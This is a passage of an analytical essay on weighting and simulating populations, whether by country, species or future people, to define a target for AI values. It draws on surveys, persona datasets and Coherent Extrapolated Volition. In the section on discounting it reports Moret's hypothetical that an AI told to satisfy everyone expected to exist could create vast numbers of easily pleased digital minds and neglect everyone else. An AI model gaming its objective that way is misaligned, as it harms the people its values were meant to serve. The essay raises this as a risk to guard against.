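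Penrose's argument doesn't apply to a simulated population that averages vote shares, because each person's answer moves the worldwide total by $W_c/N_c$, where $W_c$ is the country's weight and $N_c$ its population, whether or not the vote at home is close. Equal influence therefore requires weighting by population. The argument applies only if a developer first reduces each country to its majority answer, and even then it assumes that people vote independently, like coin tosses. Real opinions tend to shift together, so a large country's vote share can vary by several points from one question to the next, just as a small country's can. The chance of a tie is then proportional to $1/N_c$ rather than $1/\sqrt{N_c}$, and equal influence again requires weighting by population.

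The European Parliament uses another intermediate rule, degressive proportionality. Larger member states have more seats, but each of their seats represents more people. Malta has the treaty minimum of 6 seats and Germany has the maximum of 96, which gives a Maltese resident about nine times as much representation as a German one. One reason for the minimum is that a country with a single seat could send only one party, while six seats leave room for the main political views. A simulation doesn't need extra weight for this purpose, because it can record a country's vote as a share. A share of 0.80 includes the 20 percent who disagree, however small the country's weight.

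The remaining reason is political, a compromise between the equality of citizens and the equality of states. That compromise makes sense for a union that states can decline to join, but a synthetic population can include Malta without its consent. Any rule other than weighting countries by population also makes the result depend on where borders are drawn. Yugoslavia had one vote in the UN General Assembly, and its successor states now have six. Under the square-root rule, a country that splits into four equal parts doubles its combined weight, even though the total population hasn't changed.

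Weighting countries by population is therefore the best default when the constituency is made up of individuals. Small nations can be outvoted under this rule, but giving them extra weight doesn't address the problem well. If Iceland's weight were multiplied by ten, Icelanders would still be far outnumbered on questions about Iceland, and they would have more say over everyone else's affairs. The rights and stake-based weights discussed earlier would protect them more directly.

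The square root is better used to decide how many people to interview. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, offer it as a recruitment target that gives small groups extra respondents. If 160 interviews were divided among the three invented countries in proportion to population, they would get about 127, 32 and 1, and one person can't show what a nation thinks. Using the square root of population instead would give them 100, 50 and 10. The analyst can then weight the answers back to population size, so the extra interviews make the small country's estimate more reliable without making the country count for more.

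### What the survey data contain

The World Values Survey, a series of national surveys that began in 1981, is the usual source of worldwide data on values. Its latest wave covers 66 countries and territories. According to *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), each national survey is meant to use a probability sample of adult residents, mostly interviewed at home. The sample normally includes foreign residents, with an exception for countries where migrants are more than half the population. The exception matters in the Gulf states, where migrants do much of the work.

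The survey's data file offers several weights. One corrects each national sample for differences from official figures on characteristics such as age and sex. Another scales every country to the same number of respondents, usually 1,000, and a third scales countries by population. The analyst therefore chooses whether to weight countries equally or by population. If the analyst pools the raw file without choosing, each country counts in proportion to its number of interviews. Singapore has 2,012 respondents and China about 3,000, so in an unweighted pool a resident of Singapore counts roughly 150 times as much as a resident of China.

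Sampling equal numbers from each country can be sensible for other purposes. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built simulated respondents from 500 people in each of 28 European countries to compare the countries with equal precision. They point out that their pooled results reflect this design and not the population of Europe. A developer who used the same 14,000 profiles as a synthetic population of Europe would give each country one twenty-eighth of the weight, perhaps without noticing.

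GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that researchers at Anthropic assembled from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls, is a common test of whether models can reproduce national opinion. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared weighting rules on a version with 2,088 questions and 131 countries. That version contains only 28,763 country-question pairs, about a tenth of the possible number. The average question has answers from about 14 countries, and the set of countries changes from question to question, so an average over whichever countries answered would describe a different "world" each time. The dataset also gives only the share of each country's respondents who chose each answer, so researchers can use it to check a simulation but can't get profiles of individual people from it.

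### Attempts to consult the world

In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a consultation on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked model answers to contentious requests and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its rules and changed some of the rules. The consultation was a useful check on the document, but the participants were closer to an international panel of English readers than to a sample of the world. They had to read English, and roughly a third lived in the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's people.

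The Community Alignment dataset, also from 2025, covers fewer countries in more depth. Built by researchers at Meta and several universities, it contains almost 200,000 comparisons of model answers by more than 3,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants could work in the main language of their country. In a related study with representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the same countries, the team found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. The five countries have about a quarter of the world's population, and none is in Africa or East Asia. Weighting the five countries by population would give India more than two thirds of the total weight.

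Global Dialogues, a series of surveys about AI by the Collective Intelligence Project, reaches many more countries. Each wave recruits about 1,000 people online in 50 to 70 countries. Hadfield, who works for the organization, and Konya measured how well the first seven waves matched the world's population. Their score is 1 minus the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the sample and its share of the world's population. The average score for country of residence alone was 0.60, so 40 percent of the participants would have to live in a different country for the sample to match the world.

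For combinations of country, gender and age, the average score fell to 0.34. A sample of 1,000 people can't fill 2,699 categories in the right proportions, but a nearly ideal sample of that size could score 0.79. Weighting could correct some of the imbalance, but it would make the results much less precise. Hadfield and Konya calculate an average *effective sample size* of 189, so the weighted answers are about as precise as those of 189 people in an equally weighted sample. When they weighted by country and by urban or rural residence instead, the effective sample size fell to about 96, because the online samples had so few rural people.

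The World Values Survey scored only 0.20 on country, gender and age, averaged over its seven waves, despite having about 57,600 respondents per wave. It scored low because it visited about 40 countries per wave, and every country it skipped lowered its score. Its effective sample size was 5,695. Weighting can't replace the data missing from either this survey or Global Dialogues. A developer who needs reliable estimates for particular countries should prefer the World Values Survey, while Global Dialogues covers more of the world in less depth.

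The 2021 Global Assembly, a citizens' assembly on the climate and ecological crisis, came closest to a lottery among all living people. The organizers chose 100 points on the globe by lottery, giving densely populated places a higher chance of selection. Local organizations recruited candidates near each point, and a second lottery selected 100 members to match world figures on characteristics such as gender, age and education. The members met online, and local hosts provided internet connections and interpretation so that people could take part without owning a computer or speaking English.

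This method weights countries by population without anyone having to set the weights. India and China should supply about 35 of the 100 members. A country of 8.3 million people has only about one chance in ten of supplying a member, and one member would be too few to estimate its preferences. A random sample of 100 also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, more than twice the difference between weighting by population and by its square root in the example above. This isn't a criticism of the Assembly's design, since its purpose was to deliberate, but a developer would need a far larger lottery to train a model on an assembly's votes.

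### People whom the surveys miss

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimates that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. An online survey can give more weight to the few rural or poor people it reaches, but these respondents have internet access, which their neighbors may lack. If being online changes what people want from AI, which seems likely, these respondents represent offline people poorly. Interviewing people at home avoids this problem but costs far more.

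Surveys also exclude people who don't speak the languages they are offered in. The world has about 7,000 languages, and even a well-funded survey is translated into only a small fraction of them. Simulation can exclude more people. In *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, eight models answered in place of about 70,000 real participants in the Global Preference Survey, which measured traits such as patience and trust in representative national samples. The researchers used only the most common survey language in each country. For comparisons across models, they kept only the people for whom all eight had given usable answers. These two rules left 288 of the 1,000 participants in Rwanda, 316 of the 1,000 in South Africa, and half of those in India. They left out Morocco because their translation service didn't support Moroccan Arabic.

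Governments also restrict surveys. Independent pollsters can't work in North Korea, and China requires official approval for surveys with foreign partners. Some governments allow a survey but not all of its questions, so a country can be in a dataset but have no answers on the topics that matter most. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, started with 257 questions from the World Values Survey and found that only 161 were available for all 59 of their countries. Censorship is only one possible reason for such gaps, but any gap means that a worldwide target can't include real answers to that question from that country.

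Dropping a country also raises the weight of all the others. If China is missing and the remaining weights are scaled up to sum to 1, India's population weight rises from 18 to 21 percent. Rescaling this way assumes that people in China would have answered like the average of everyone else. The average of similar neighboring countries would usually be a better guess, and the developer should label it as a guess.

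### Are simulated countries different enough?

A developer can try to get around these gaps through simulation, by asking a model to answer as a person from any country, but the answers change too little from one country to the next. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) placed a model's answers on a well-known map of national values, with one axis running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. When the model was asked for the answers of a typical person, without a named country, its answers fell among those of the Catholic countries of Europe. Naming a country moved the answers in the right direction, but not far enough.

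The team tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on ten countries. The usual prompts worked fairly well for the United Kingdom but much worse for underrepresented countries such as Ghana. Larger models were not clearly better when the prompt gave only a country, so using a bigger model is unlikely to fix the problem by itself.

In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) measured the lack of variation directly by having two small open models answer 42 questions as people from 30 European countries. One model's country averages were only 0.22 times as spread out as the real ones when the prompt gave just a country, and 0.28 times when it gave a full personal profile. Averaged across the questions, the errors were also in the same direction for all 30 countries. These models are far from the best available, so the figures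 may not carry over to newer ones, but the pattern matches what Abels and colleagues found with current models.

A simple calculation shows how this affects country weights. Suppose a simulation returns $\hat p_c = a + \lambda p_c$, where $a$ is a constant error and $\lambda$ is the fraction of the real differences that survives. For two sets of country weights $W$ and $W'$, the difference between the simulated totals is

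$$\sum_c (W_c - W'_c)\,\hat p_c = \lambda \sum_c (W_c - W'_c)\,p_c$$

The constant cancels because each set of weights adds up to 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.25, changing the weights moves the target only a quarter as far as it should. Suppose the simulated shares in the three invented countries are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, with the same unweighted average as before. The totals become 0.561 by head, 0.572 by square root and 0.600 by country. $x$ now wins under all three schemes, although most people in these countries prefer $y$. A developer might mistake this agreement for evidence that the result is robust.

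This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the model puts the countries in the right order. In Wang's main test, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was only 0.44, and the model ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions. Much of this error came from numerical scales with no label showing which end meant agreement. Labeling both ends largely fixed the reversals, so a careful prompt can remove one source of error. A forced choice between two outcomes also avoids this problem because it has no scale to misread.

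The study of economic preferences used larger models and covered 74 countries. The models reproduced many of the differences associated with age, gender and cognitive ability, but they matched the human data less well when the researchers averaged individual answers by country. This looks like the opposite of Wang's result, where the models ranked countries moderately well but could hardly tell individuals within a country apart. The two studies used different questions, and age and gender may predict a person's appetite for risk better than they predict trust in parliament. In both studies, simulated country averages were a poor substitute for real ones.

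Both that study and the one by Jian and colleagues found that models simulate richer and more technologically advanced countries better. In the study of economic preferences, accuracy was not related to population size or the number of internet users. Weighting countries by population therefore puts a lot of weight on places that models may simulate badly. The size of the problem is uncertain. In the nine open models that Jian and colleagues tested, accuracy typically varied by only 3 to 5 percent of its average from country to country, so those models did not fail completely outside rich countries.

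Prompting in the local language is a natural remedy, but the results are mixed. Jian and colleagues found that it generally improved accuracy, though not for every model. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, found that a model's moral judgments varied with the language of the question, but not in a way that preserved the differences between nations.

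Abels and colleagues had more success with profiles that describe a person's values. They turned real World Values Survey participants' answers to some questions into short descriptions, then asked the models to predict the participants' answers to others. Errors fell in most combinations of model and country, and fell most in countries such as Ghana. The team also developed a correction that spreads out the simulated answers within a country while keeping their average the same. The correction helps on a ten-point scale, but it can't change the result of a vote between two outcomes, because the vote share is the average that the correction keeps the same.

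Value profiles also require a real survey of the country concerned, so they can't be used where no survey exists. Where recent national data exist, even a crude estimate can be more accurate than a simulation. Wang predicted each country's averages from those of its regional neighbors, without a language model. The typical error was 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for the simulation, and the neighbor-based estimate was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions.

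## Can those who cannot answer a survey be counted?

A developer who has no survey from one country can estimate its people's answers from surveys of neighboring countries. No similar substitute exists for a newborn baby, a person who will be born in 2150, or a hen. Yet some of these beings have a lot at stake in a powerful model's values, and there are many of them. Baum points out that children under 15 alone make up about a quarter of living people. The World Values Survey interviews only adults.

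Beings who can't answer a survey can influence the target utility in two ways. With indirect inclusion, adult respondents keep all the weight, and everyone else counts only as far as those respondents care about them. For example, a father may vote with his baby in mind, and a vegetarian with hens in mind. With direct inclusion, the developer adds cells for the beings who can't answer, gives each cell its own weight, and finds a *proxy*, a person or a prompted model that answers on their behalf.

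### Starting from living humans

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal to give an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. His answer was whatever humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had matured longer as a society. The AI would model people's minds, predict what they would wish for under those conditions, and act where those wishes agreed. The minds it starts from are the extrapolation base, this proposal's version of a constituency.

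Yudkowsky's base was everyone then alive, about six billion people. He expected the future to hold "trillions or quadrillions or octillions of lives", but thought that some key decisions rightly belong to the living, because later minds will develop from theirs. A narrow base can also be corrected later. If a majority of the living would, on reflection, want chimpanzees to have a say, that majority can include them in the next round.

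He also worried about extrapolating the wishes of infants, or of people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, purely as individuals. A six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an adult, so a system that served only the infant's own wishes might turn it into something its parents wouldn't recognize. In a collective extrapolation, other people's wishes can protect it.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives several reasons for leaving out other mammals. People might be wrong to think that mammals matter ethically, and including them from the start could make the mistake permanent. Extrapolated animals might also have very strange preferences and outvote humans. Finally, including animals would favor the people who care about them over the people who don't, which could start a fight over whose values the AI follows.

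The Arbital article concedes that the worries about error and strange preferences would equally justify extrapolating only a project's sponsors. Its case therefore depends mostly on fairness among people who can support the project or object to it, and animals can do neither. But babies can't either, and the article includes them, partly because ignoring powerless living people seems unkind and partly because they will live in the future the AI shapes. Both reasons also apply to many animals.

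### Including every sentient being

Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues for including every sentient being, meaning any that can have good or bad experiences. He imagines an AI that extrapolates only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive whose company built it. After enough reflection, the men might want women's interests to count equally, but few people would accept the risk that they wouldn't. Animals and digital minds face the same risk if the AI extrapolates only human wishes. Moret thinks their risk is greater, since people already inflict enormous suffering on farmed animals for taste. Digital minds may also be easy to copy, so neglecting them could cause suffering on a vast scale.

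Because nobody can be certain which beings are sentient, Moret would include any with a non-negligible chance of it. He responds to the worry about strange preferences by arguing that potential victims would be in the base too, and that few desires are stronger than the desire to escape intense suffering. He is still unsure whether anyone should try his proposal. An AI that valued digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then misjudge their suffering, and a backlash from people who want a human-only base could leave animals worse off.

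Both sides' arguments rely on strength of feeling, which vote shares don't record. Arbital reassures animal lovers that few people would gain much from hurting animals, so a small minority with strong objections should prevail. That minority would lose in a simulated assembly like that of Mazeika and colleagues. If 10 percent of respondents passionately oppose small cages for hens and 90 percent mildly prefer cheaper eggs, the vote share against the cages is 0.10. Indirect inclusion therefore protects animals much less in a simulated assembly than in Yudkowsky's proposal. Under direct inclusion, too, a proxy's vote for a suffering hen counts no more than a shopper's vote for cheap eggs unless the developer gives it extra weight.

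### What happens when people stand in for others

Parents are the obvious proxies for children. In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny suggested giving children votes that their parents would cast. A developer can do the equivalent in a synthetic population by adding each child's weight to the parents' weight. Suppose a town has 25 children, 30 parents and 45 other adults, and that 58 percent of the parents and 42 percent of the other adults prefer $x$ to $y$. Counting adults alone gives $x$ a vote share of 48.4 percent. Adding the children's weight raises it to 50.8 percent and reverses the majority.

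Real voters may react to a rule that gives some people extra votes on behalf of children. *Future Design* (Saijo, 2018) describes a laboratory election between a large reward for the current generation and an even split with a future generation that had no vote. Many participants with a single vote chose the even split under ordinary voting, but half of them switched to the selfish option when other participants received an extra vote for a child. Simulated respondents can't react this way unless the prompt mentions the weights, so a simulation could fail to show the problem.

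Another idea is to give younger adults more weight because they will live with the results for longer. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested giving the youngest voters six times the weight of the oldest. But age may be a poor guide to concern for the distant future. Saijo reviews Japanese experiments on public debt in which support for sharing the burden with later generations fell only slightly with age. In a Tokyo survey, people became more willing to speak for unborn generations as they had children and then grandchildren.

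In Saijo's research program, future design, living people play the part of future ones. In its first experiment, groups of three students represented successive generations. The first group could share $36 or $27, and whenever a group took the larger sum, both of the next group's options fell by $9. Only 28 percent of groups took the smaller sum under these rules alone. When the experimenters also asked one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of later groups, 60 percent took it, although that member's payment still depended on the group's choice.

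The effect of an imaginary future person varies by place. In Bogra, a rural area of Bangladesh, including one raised the share of groups making the sustainable choice from 74 to 86 percent. In the capital, Dhaka, the share was 31 percent without one and 29 percent with one. It reached 85 percent in Dhaka under a different procedure, in which all three members chose first as the future generation and then as themselves, with a majority vote if the two choices differed.

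Taking on the role can change individual answers too. In *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 950 people in Taiwan. A random half imagined a trip to 2050, wrote down what they saw, and then compared policies as representatives of future generations. They were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than the other half to choose a carbon tax over no tax. The instructions also reminded them that today's emissions affect the future climate, and this reminder may explain some of the difference.

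These results don't transfer easily to a simulated assembly. In a group of three, the student speaking for later generations couldn't impose a decision, so much of the effect probably came from discussion. Simulated respondents who vote separately can't persuade one another, and an imaginary future person among six of them would add only one vote. A developer could instead have every simulated respondent take the imaginary trip to 2050, which would give future people some influence, but nobody could say how much.

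Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, used language models to represent absent people at a real 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Their tool transcribed the conversation, invented three people whom the decisions might affect, and wrote out their disagreements and the points the students had missed. The invented people were often local business owners or university maintenance staff. Delegates said the tool helped them discuss missing perspectives, and some groups added questions about the cost to small businesses. They found the tool's suggested questions less useful, partly because these were too general.

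One delegate warned that the tool could become a poor substitute for inviting a wider range of people. This is a fair warning, since the organizers could have invited a shopkeeper. The characters also had no votes, so students could ignore a bad suggestion, but a proxy vote in a training target has an effect whether or not anyone finds it convincing.

### The swamping problem

Once proxies have votes, their weights matter enormously. Let $N_k$ be the number of beings in group $k$ and $d_k$ a discount that says how much each one counts compared with a living person. The group's weight is then

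$$w_k = \frac{d_k N_k}{\sum_j d_j N_j}$$

Counting every being once means setting all the discounts to 1. More than 25 billion chickens are alive at any time, according to figures from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, and there are about 8.3 billion people. In a population of only people and chickens, chickens would have 75 percent of the weight. If their proxies all gave the same answer, it would win even if all people agreed on another.

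Counting future people could give them nearly all the weight. With Yudkowsky's lowest figure, a trillion future lives, today's population would get 0.8 percent. With a quadrillion, that share would be less than a thousandth of 1 percent.

Swamping distorts the result even when the new voters don't care about a question. A chicken has no view on who should run the central bank, and a forced choice would presumably record its indifference as an even split. If 90 percent of people prefer one candidate, adding 25 billion even splits cuts the vote share to 60 percent and the utility gap from 1.28 to 0.25, assuming the square root term in the Thurstonian formula equals 1. Weighting by stake, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose, would avoid this by giving chickens no weight on that question, but it wouldn't prevent swamping on questions about cages, where chickens have an obvious stake.

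### Three ways to discount

A developer could multiply each future person's weight by the probability that the person will exist, but there could be so many future people that they would dominate even at a small probability. With a 1 percent chance of existing, a quadrillion future people would still have about 1,200 times the weight of everyone alive. The two groups would have equal weight only if the chance were about 1 in 120,000, and nobody can estimate such a chance reliably. The discount also wouldn't reduce the weight of chickens, which already exist.

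Weighting beings by how likely they are to exist also creates a loophole, because an AI's actions affect who will exist. Moret warns that an AI told to satisfy everyone expected to exist after it acts could create vast numbers of easily pleased digital minds and ignore everybody else. He would count only the beings that exist when the AI makes its decision and add new ones as they appear. This closes the loophole, but it gives future people no direct say until they exist, by which time a mine may be empty or a species extinct. It also requires a system that keeps updating the set of beings it counts, which wouldn't happen if a developer trained a model once on a fixed set of votes.

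The natural way to discount an animal's weight is by its capacity for welfare, meaning how good or bad its life can feel. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, estimated this capacity for several farmed species. Its median estimate for a chicken was about 0.33 of a human's, with a 90 percent range from 0.002 to 0.87. The table applies these figures to a hypothetical vote in which 40 percent of people prefer a ban on small cages to cheaper eggs, and proxies for all 25 billion chickens vote for the ban.

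| Weight given to chickens | Their share of the total | Vote share for the ban | Utility gap in favor of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 40% | −0.25 |
| 0.002 each | 0.6% | 40% | −0.24 |
| A fixed tenth of the total | 10% | 46% | −0.10 |
| 0.33 each | 50% | 70% | 0.52 |
| 0.87 each | 72% | 83% | 0.97 |
| 1 each | 75% | 85% | 1.04 |

The majority changes when a chicken counts for about one fifteenth of a person, a weight well inside the estimated range. More opinion polls won't narrow that range. They could show how much people think a chicken should count, but using their answers would return the decision to humans, and chickens would again be included only indirectly.

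If a severe brain injury reduced someone's capacity for welfare, discounting by capacity would give that person less weight, which most people would find repugnant. A developer could give every human full weight, but would then need a reason other than capacity to give a chicken less weight.

A fixed block of seats avoids counting heads. Suppose proxies have a share $s$ of the total weight, and let $p_h$ and $p_n$ be the vote shares among living people and proxies. The combined vote share is

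$$p = (1-s)\,p_h + s\,p_n$$

If the proxies' block is one tenth of the vote, an option they all support needs just over 44 percent of the human vote to win. The proxies can decide close questions but can't overrule a large human majority, however many beings they stand for. Copying digital minds wouldn't increase their influence as long as the block stays fixed.

The size of the block is still a political choice. If a chicken has a third of a person's capacity for welfare, giving the block a tenth of the weight is far too little. Counting heads inside the block also causes the same problem, because chickens would outnumber the world's roughly 1.5 billion cattle by about 17 to 1. Even so, a small block is the easiest of these rules to defend for a model trained today, because its largest possible effect is known in advance and critics can see who chose it.

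### No human answers to check against

Researchers could measure the errors of simulated Koreans because real Koreans had answered the same questions. There is no such survey of hens or of people in 2150. The true vote share $p_j$ in the earlier error formula is unknown for these cells, so nobody can measure the size or direction of the simulated share's error. A model prompted to answer as a hen draws on what people have written about hens, including farming manuals, campaign leaflets and children's books. Agreement between two models may show only that they learned from similar texts.

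Animals provide some evidence through their behavior. Researchers can measure how hard a hen will push against a weighted door to reach a nest box. Tests of this kind could check a proxy's answers about housing, but not its vote on a carbon tax. And as Baum notes, interpreting behavior or brain scans takes sweeping assumptions about what it is like to be the animal.

To test whether a model can predict how future people would answer a survey, a developer could train one only on text from before 1981 and have it predict the answers people gave to the World Values Survey forty years later. Accurate predictions would be encouraging, but they wouldn't prove that the next forty years will be as predictable, particularly if AI changes what people value.

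Children are easier to represent because older ones can answer simple questions, and researchers can compare those answers with parents' guesses. Some people with dementia stated their wishes before they became ill, although their present wishes may differ. People who have had severe cognitive disabilities from birth may have no such record, in which case a proxy has to rely on those who know them well.

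AI systems are the exception because they can answer any number of survey questions. But their answers depend on how their developers trained them, so a company that let its own model vote on the next model's values could be giving itself a second vote.

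## Where do the profiles come from, and whom do they leave out?

A developer who wants to simulate living adults needs a list of profiles that resembles them. It is fairly easy to match the share of women or of people over 65, but harder to match the *joint distribution*, which is the share of every combination of characteristics, such as retired women over 65 in Ohio. The methods for producing profiles differ mainly in which combinations they get right. Developers can draw whole records from a census file, copy the profiles of survey respondents, combine separately published totals, or have a language model write the profiles.

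### Whole census records

Mazeika and colleagues base their simulated assembly on American Community Survey records from the Public Use Microdata Sample. Ye, Li and colleagues point out in *MetaPersona* (2026) that copying whole rows from such a file preserves the joint distribution by construction.

The rows are based on real people, but the Census Bureau alters some of the data to protect their privacy. It swaps some households' data with those of similar neighbors, changes some ages and replaces extreme values. In the 2017 file, for example, a New Yorker aged 103 appears as 95. These changes would rarely affect a vote share. A more serious limitation is that the survey has no questions about party, religion or opinions, so a developer must get those from somewhere else.

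Each row also has a person weight, which the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using the American Community Survey Public Use Microdata Sample Files* (2021) defines as the number of people the record represents. The file contains roughly one person in a hundred, so a typical weight is near 100. Weights vary because the survey contacts households in small communities at higher rates and some groups respond less often.

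The U.S. Census Bureau's *Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS) Accuracy of the Data (2023)* describes how the bureau calculates the weights. Each record starts with its weight from the full survey, multiplied by a factor that accounts for the records the public file omits. For people in households, the bureau then adjusts the weights to match published totals, first for household roles such as householder and spouse, then for combinations of race or ethnicity, sex and 13 age groups. It repeats these two steps within each local area until the totals agree as closely as possible.

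The bureau handles people in *group quarters*, such as prisons, nursing homes, dormitories and barracks, separately. The file includes interview records for about 1 percent of them and a similar number of imputed records, which are copies of interview records that the bureau assigns to facilities it didn't sample. Group quarters therefore have about twice as many rows per resident as households do. They housed about 2.5 percent of Americans in 2020, but would supply nearly 5 percent of the profiles if a program picked rows at random and ignored the weights.

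An unweighted draw can also change a result. Suppose a file has 1,000 rural records with a weight of 60 each and 1,000 urban records with a weight of 130 each. If 40 percent of rural people and 60 percent of urban people prefer $x$ to $y$, an unweighted draw gives an even split on average. With weights, $x$ gets 53.7 percent of the vote, because rural people are 32 percent of the population.

The simplest solution is to draw each row with probability proportional to its weight and then count every vote equally. Ashkinaze and colleagues do this in their Plurals software, using the weights in an election survey. A developer can instead draw rows with equal probability and weight the votes afterwards, but weighting both the draw and the votes would apply the weights twice.

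Mazeika and colleagues call their profiles demographically representative of the US population, but they mention neither person weights nor an age limit when describing their sampling. Children make up about 22 percent of US residents. If the team sampled from all ages, about three quarters of the six-person panels would have included at least one child, and the program would have assigned each child a political party by coin toss. The team may have used the weights and excluded children without reporting it. Weighting and age limits both affect who votes, so a developer should report them.

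### Copied survey respondents

A political survey can supply the opinions that a census lacks. In 2023 the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced "silicon sampling", in which a language model answers from the profile of each real participant in a survey. They used GPT-3 and profiles from the American National Election Studies. *Random Silicon Sampling* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that the simulated and human responses correlated at above 0.90.

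Copying respondents preserves the joint distribution of everything the survey asked about, including how party and church attendance vary with age. But a survey has thousands of respondents, while the census file has millions of rows, so the survey misses many rare combinations. People who agree to a long political interview probably care more about politics than their neighbors do. The survey's weights can correct for age or education, but they can't fully correct for interest in politics, because the population totals don't record it.

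A developer can combine the two sources by giving each census record the party of a survey respondent with the same age group, sex, education and region. Unlike assigning party at random, this preserves the relationship between party and those four variables, but it preserves other relationships, such as that between party and occupation, only as far as the four variables explain them.

### Profiles from separate totals

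Many governments publish tables of totals but no individual records. The easiest way to create synthetic people from these tables is to draw each attribute independently, using only that attribute's totals. Each attribute's distribution then comes out right on average, but the combinations of attributes may not. In an invented population where 25 percent of adults are 65 or over and 24 percent are retired, independent draws would make about three quarters of retirees younger than 65.

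| | Real share | Share from independent draws | Share preferring $x$ to $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over, retired | 20% | 6% | 80% |
| 65 or over, not retired | 5% | 19% | 50% |
| Under 65, retired | 4% | 18% | 50% |
| Under 65, not retired | 71% | 57% | 42% |
| **Vote share for $x$** | **50.3%** | **47.2%** | |

Independent draws remove more than two thirds of the older retirees and produce more than four times as many young retirees as there should be. Both columns have the same margins, so checking age and retirement separately would not reveal the error, even though it switches the majority from $x$ to $y$.

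The size of the shift depends on how the attributes interact. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which independent draws understate the first cell, here 0.14, and number the vote shares from top to bottom. The vote share then falls by

$$\delta\,(p_1 - p_2 - p_3 + p_4)$$

which is $0.14 \times 0.22$, or about 3 percentage points. The expression in brackets is zero if retirement changes people's preferences by the same amount at every age. In that case the margins are sufficient, however strange some of the profiles look. A developer therefore needs the joint distribution most for questions on which one characteristic changes the effect of another.

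This helps to explain a surprising result from Sun and colleagues, who got a more accurate vote share from less realistic profiles. They started with the 5,441 respondents to a 2020 election survey and used GPT-3.5 to simulate votes from two sets of profiles. One set copied the real respondents, and the other drew eight attributes, including race, age, party and ideology, independently of one another. Joe Biden's share was 58.9 percent among the real respondents, 55.6 percent with the copied profiles, and between 56.6 and 58.0 percent in ten runs with the independent ones.

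This is weak evidence for independent draws. Breaking up the real combinations moved the simulated vote by 1.0 to 2.4 points, which happened to offset part of the model's own error. On another question, it could just as easily add to the error. The team also tested independent draws on ten policy questions, using margins for particular groups such as women or Republicans, and the match was far worse. The average distance, where zero is a perfect match, was 0.0004 for the presidential vote, but on the policy questions it ranged from 0.25 for white respondents to 0.63 for Black respondents.

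### Public persona sets

A developer can also download a ready-made population. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and trains language models, publishes the *Nemotron-Personas* series, which covers ten countries, with between 100,000 records for Vietnam and 3 million for India. Each record describes one fictional person, so the number of records is the relevant figure for a vote. NVIDIA advertises larger numbers of "personas" because it counts several descriptions of each person, on topics such as work, sports and travel.

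NVIDIA starts from published totals and draws attributes with a probabilistic graphical model, which links some attributes directly and treats others as unrelated once the linked ones are known. A language model then writes the descriptions. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025) discloses, for example, that occupation doesn't depend on zip code among people of the same education, age and sex. Within any such group, farmers would then be as common in Manhattan as in rural Iowa. For its Japanese set, NVIDIA assumes that occupation doesn't depend on education among people of the same sex and prefecture. That assumption could matter a great deal for a vote on university funding.

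In *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, Bae (2026) mainly audits the Korean set but also compares the US set with American Community Survey data. The US set overstated the share of women among construction laborers by 46.5 percentage points (about half instead of 4 percent) and understated it among customer service representatives by 26 points. The zip-code assumption can't explain these errors, because it allows occupation to depend on sex. Reading a dataset's disclosed assumptions therefore doesn't replace checking the combinations that matter.

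These sets already affect real models. *Designing Nemotron Personas* reports that when NVIDIA generates practice conversations for training its Nemotron models, one language model plays the user with a profile from the US set. This influences which people the trained model learns to serve, though it isn't a vote on the model's values.

### Quotas

Survey companies often use quotas to make a sample resemble a population. They set each quota by multiplying the group's census share by the number of interviews. If women aged 30 to 39 in one region are 1.5 percent of adults, a company running a survey of 1,000 people recruits 15 of them and then stops recruiting from that group. Quotas for every combination of traits require a detailed census table and can take a long time to fill, so companies often set separate quotas for age, sex and region. Like separate margins, separate quotas don't control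 how traits combine, so a panel of 100 adults with 25 people aged 65 or over and 24 retirees could match either column of the retirement table.

In a random sample, everyone in the frame has a known probability of selection, so a statistician can calculate a margin of error, although refusals can still bias the result. In a quota sample, the company fills each group with whoever is easiest to recruit. Suppose 30 percent of women in their thirties are easy to reach, and 70 percent of those women prefer $x$, compared with 50 percent of the others. The true vote share in the group is 56 percent. If four fifths of the women who fill the quota are easy to reach, the sample gives 66 percent. The estimate is 10 points too high even though the quota is full, and more interviews of the same kind would not reduce the error.

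The best-known failure of quota sampling came in the 1948 US presidential election, when the major polls predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman. Interviewers could choose whom to approach within each quota, and they tended to pick people who were better off and more Republican. Quotas were only part of the problem, because the polls also stopped too early to catch voters who changed their minds late.

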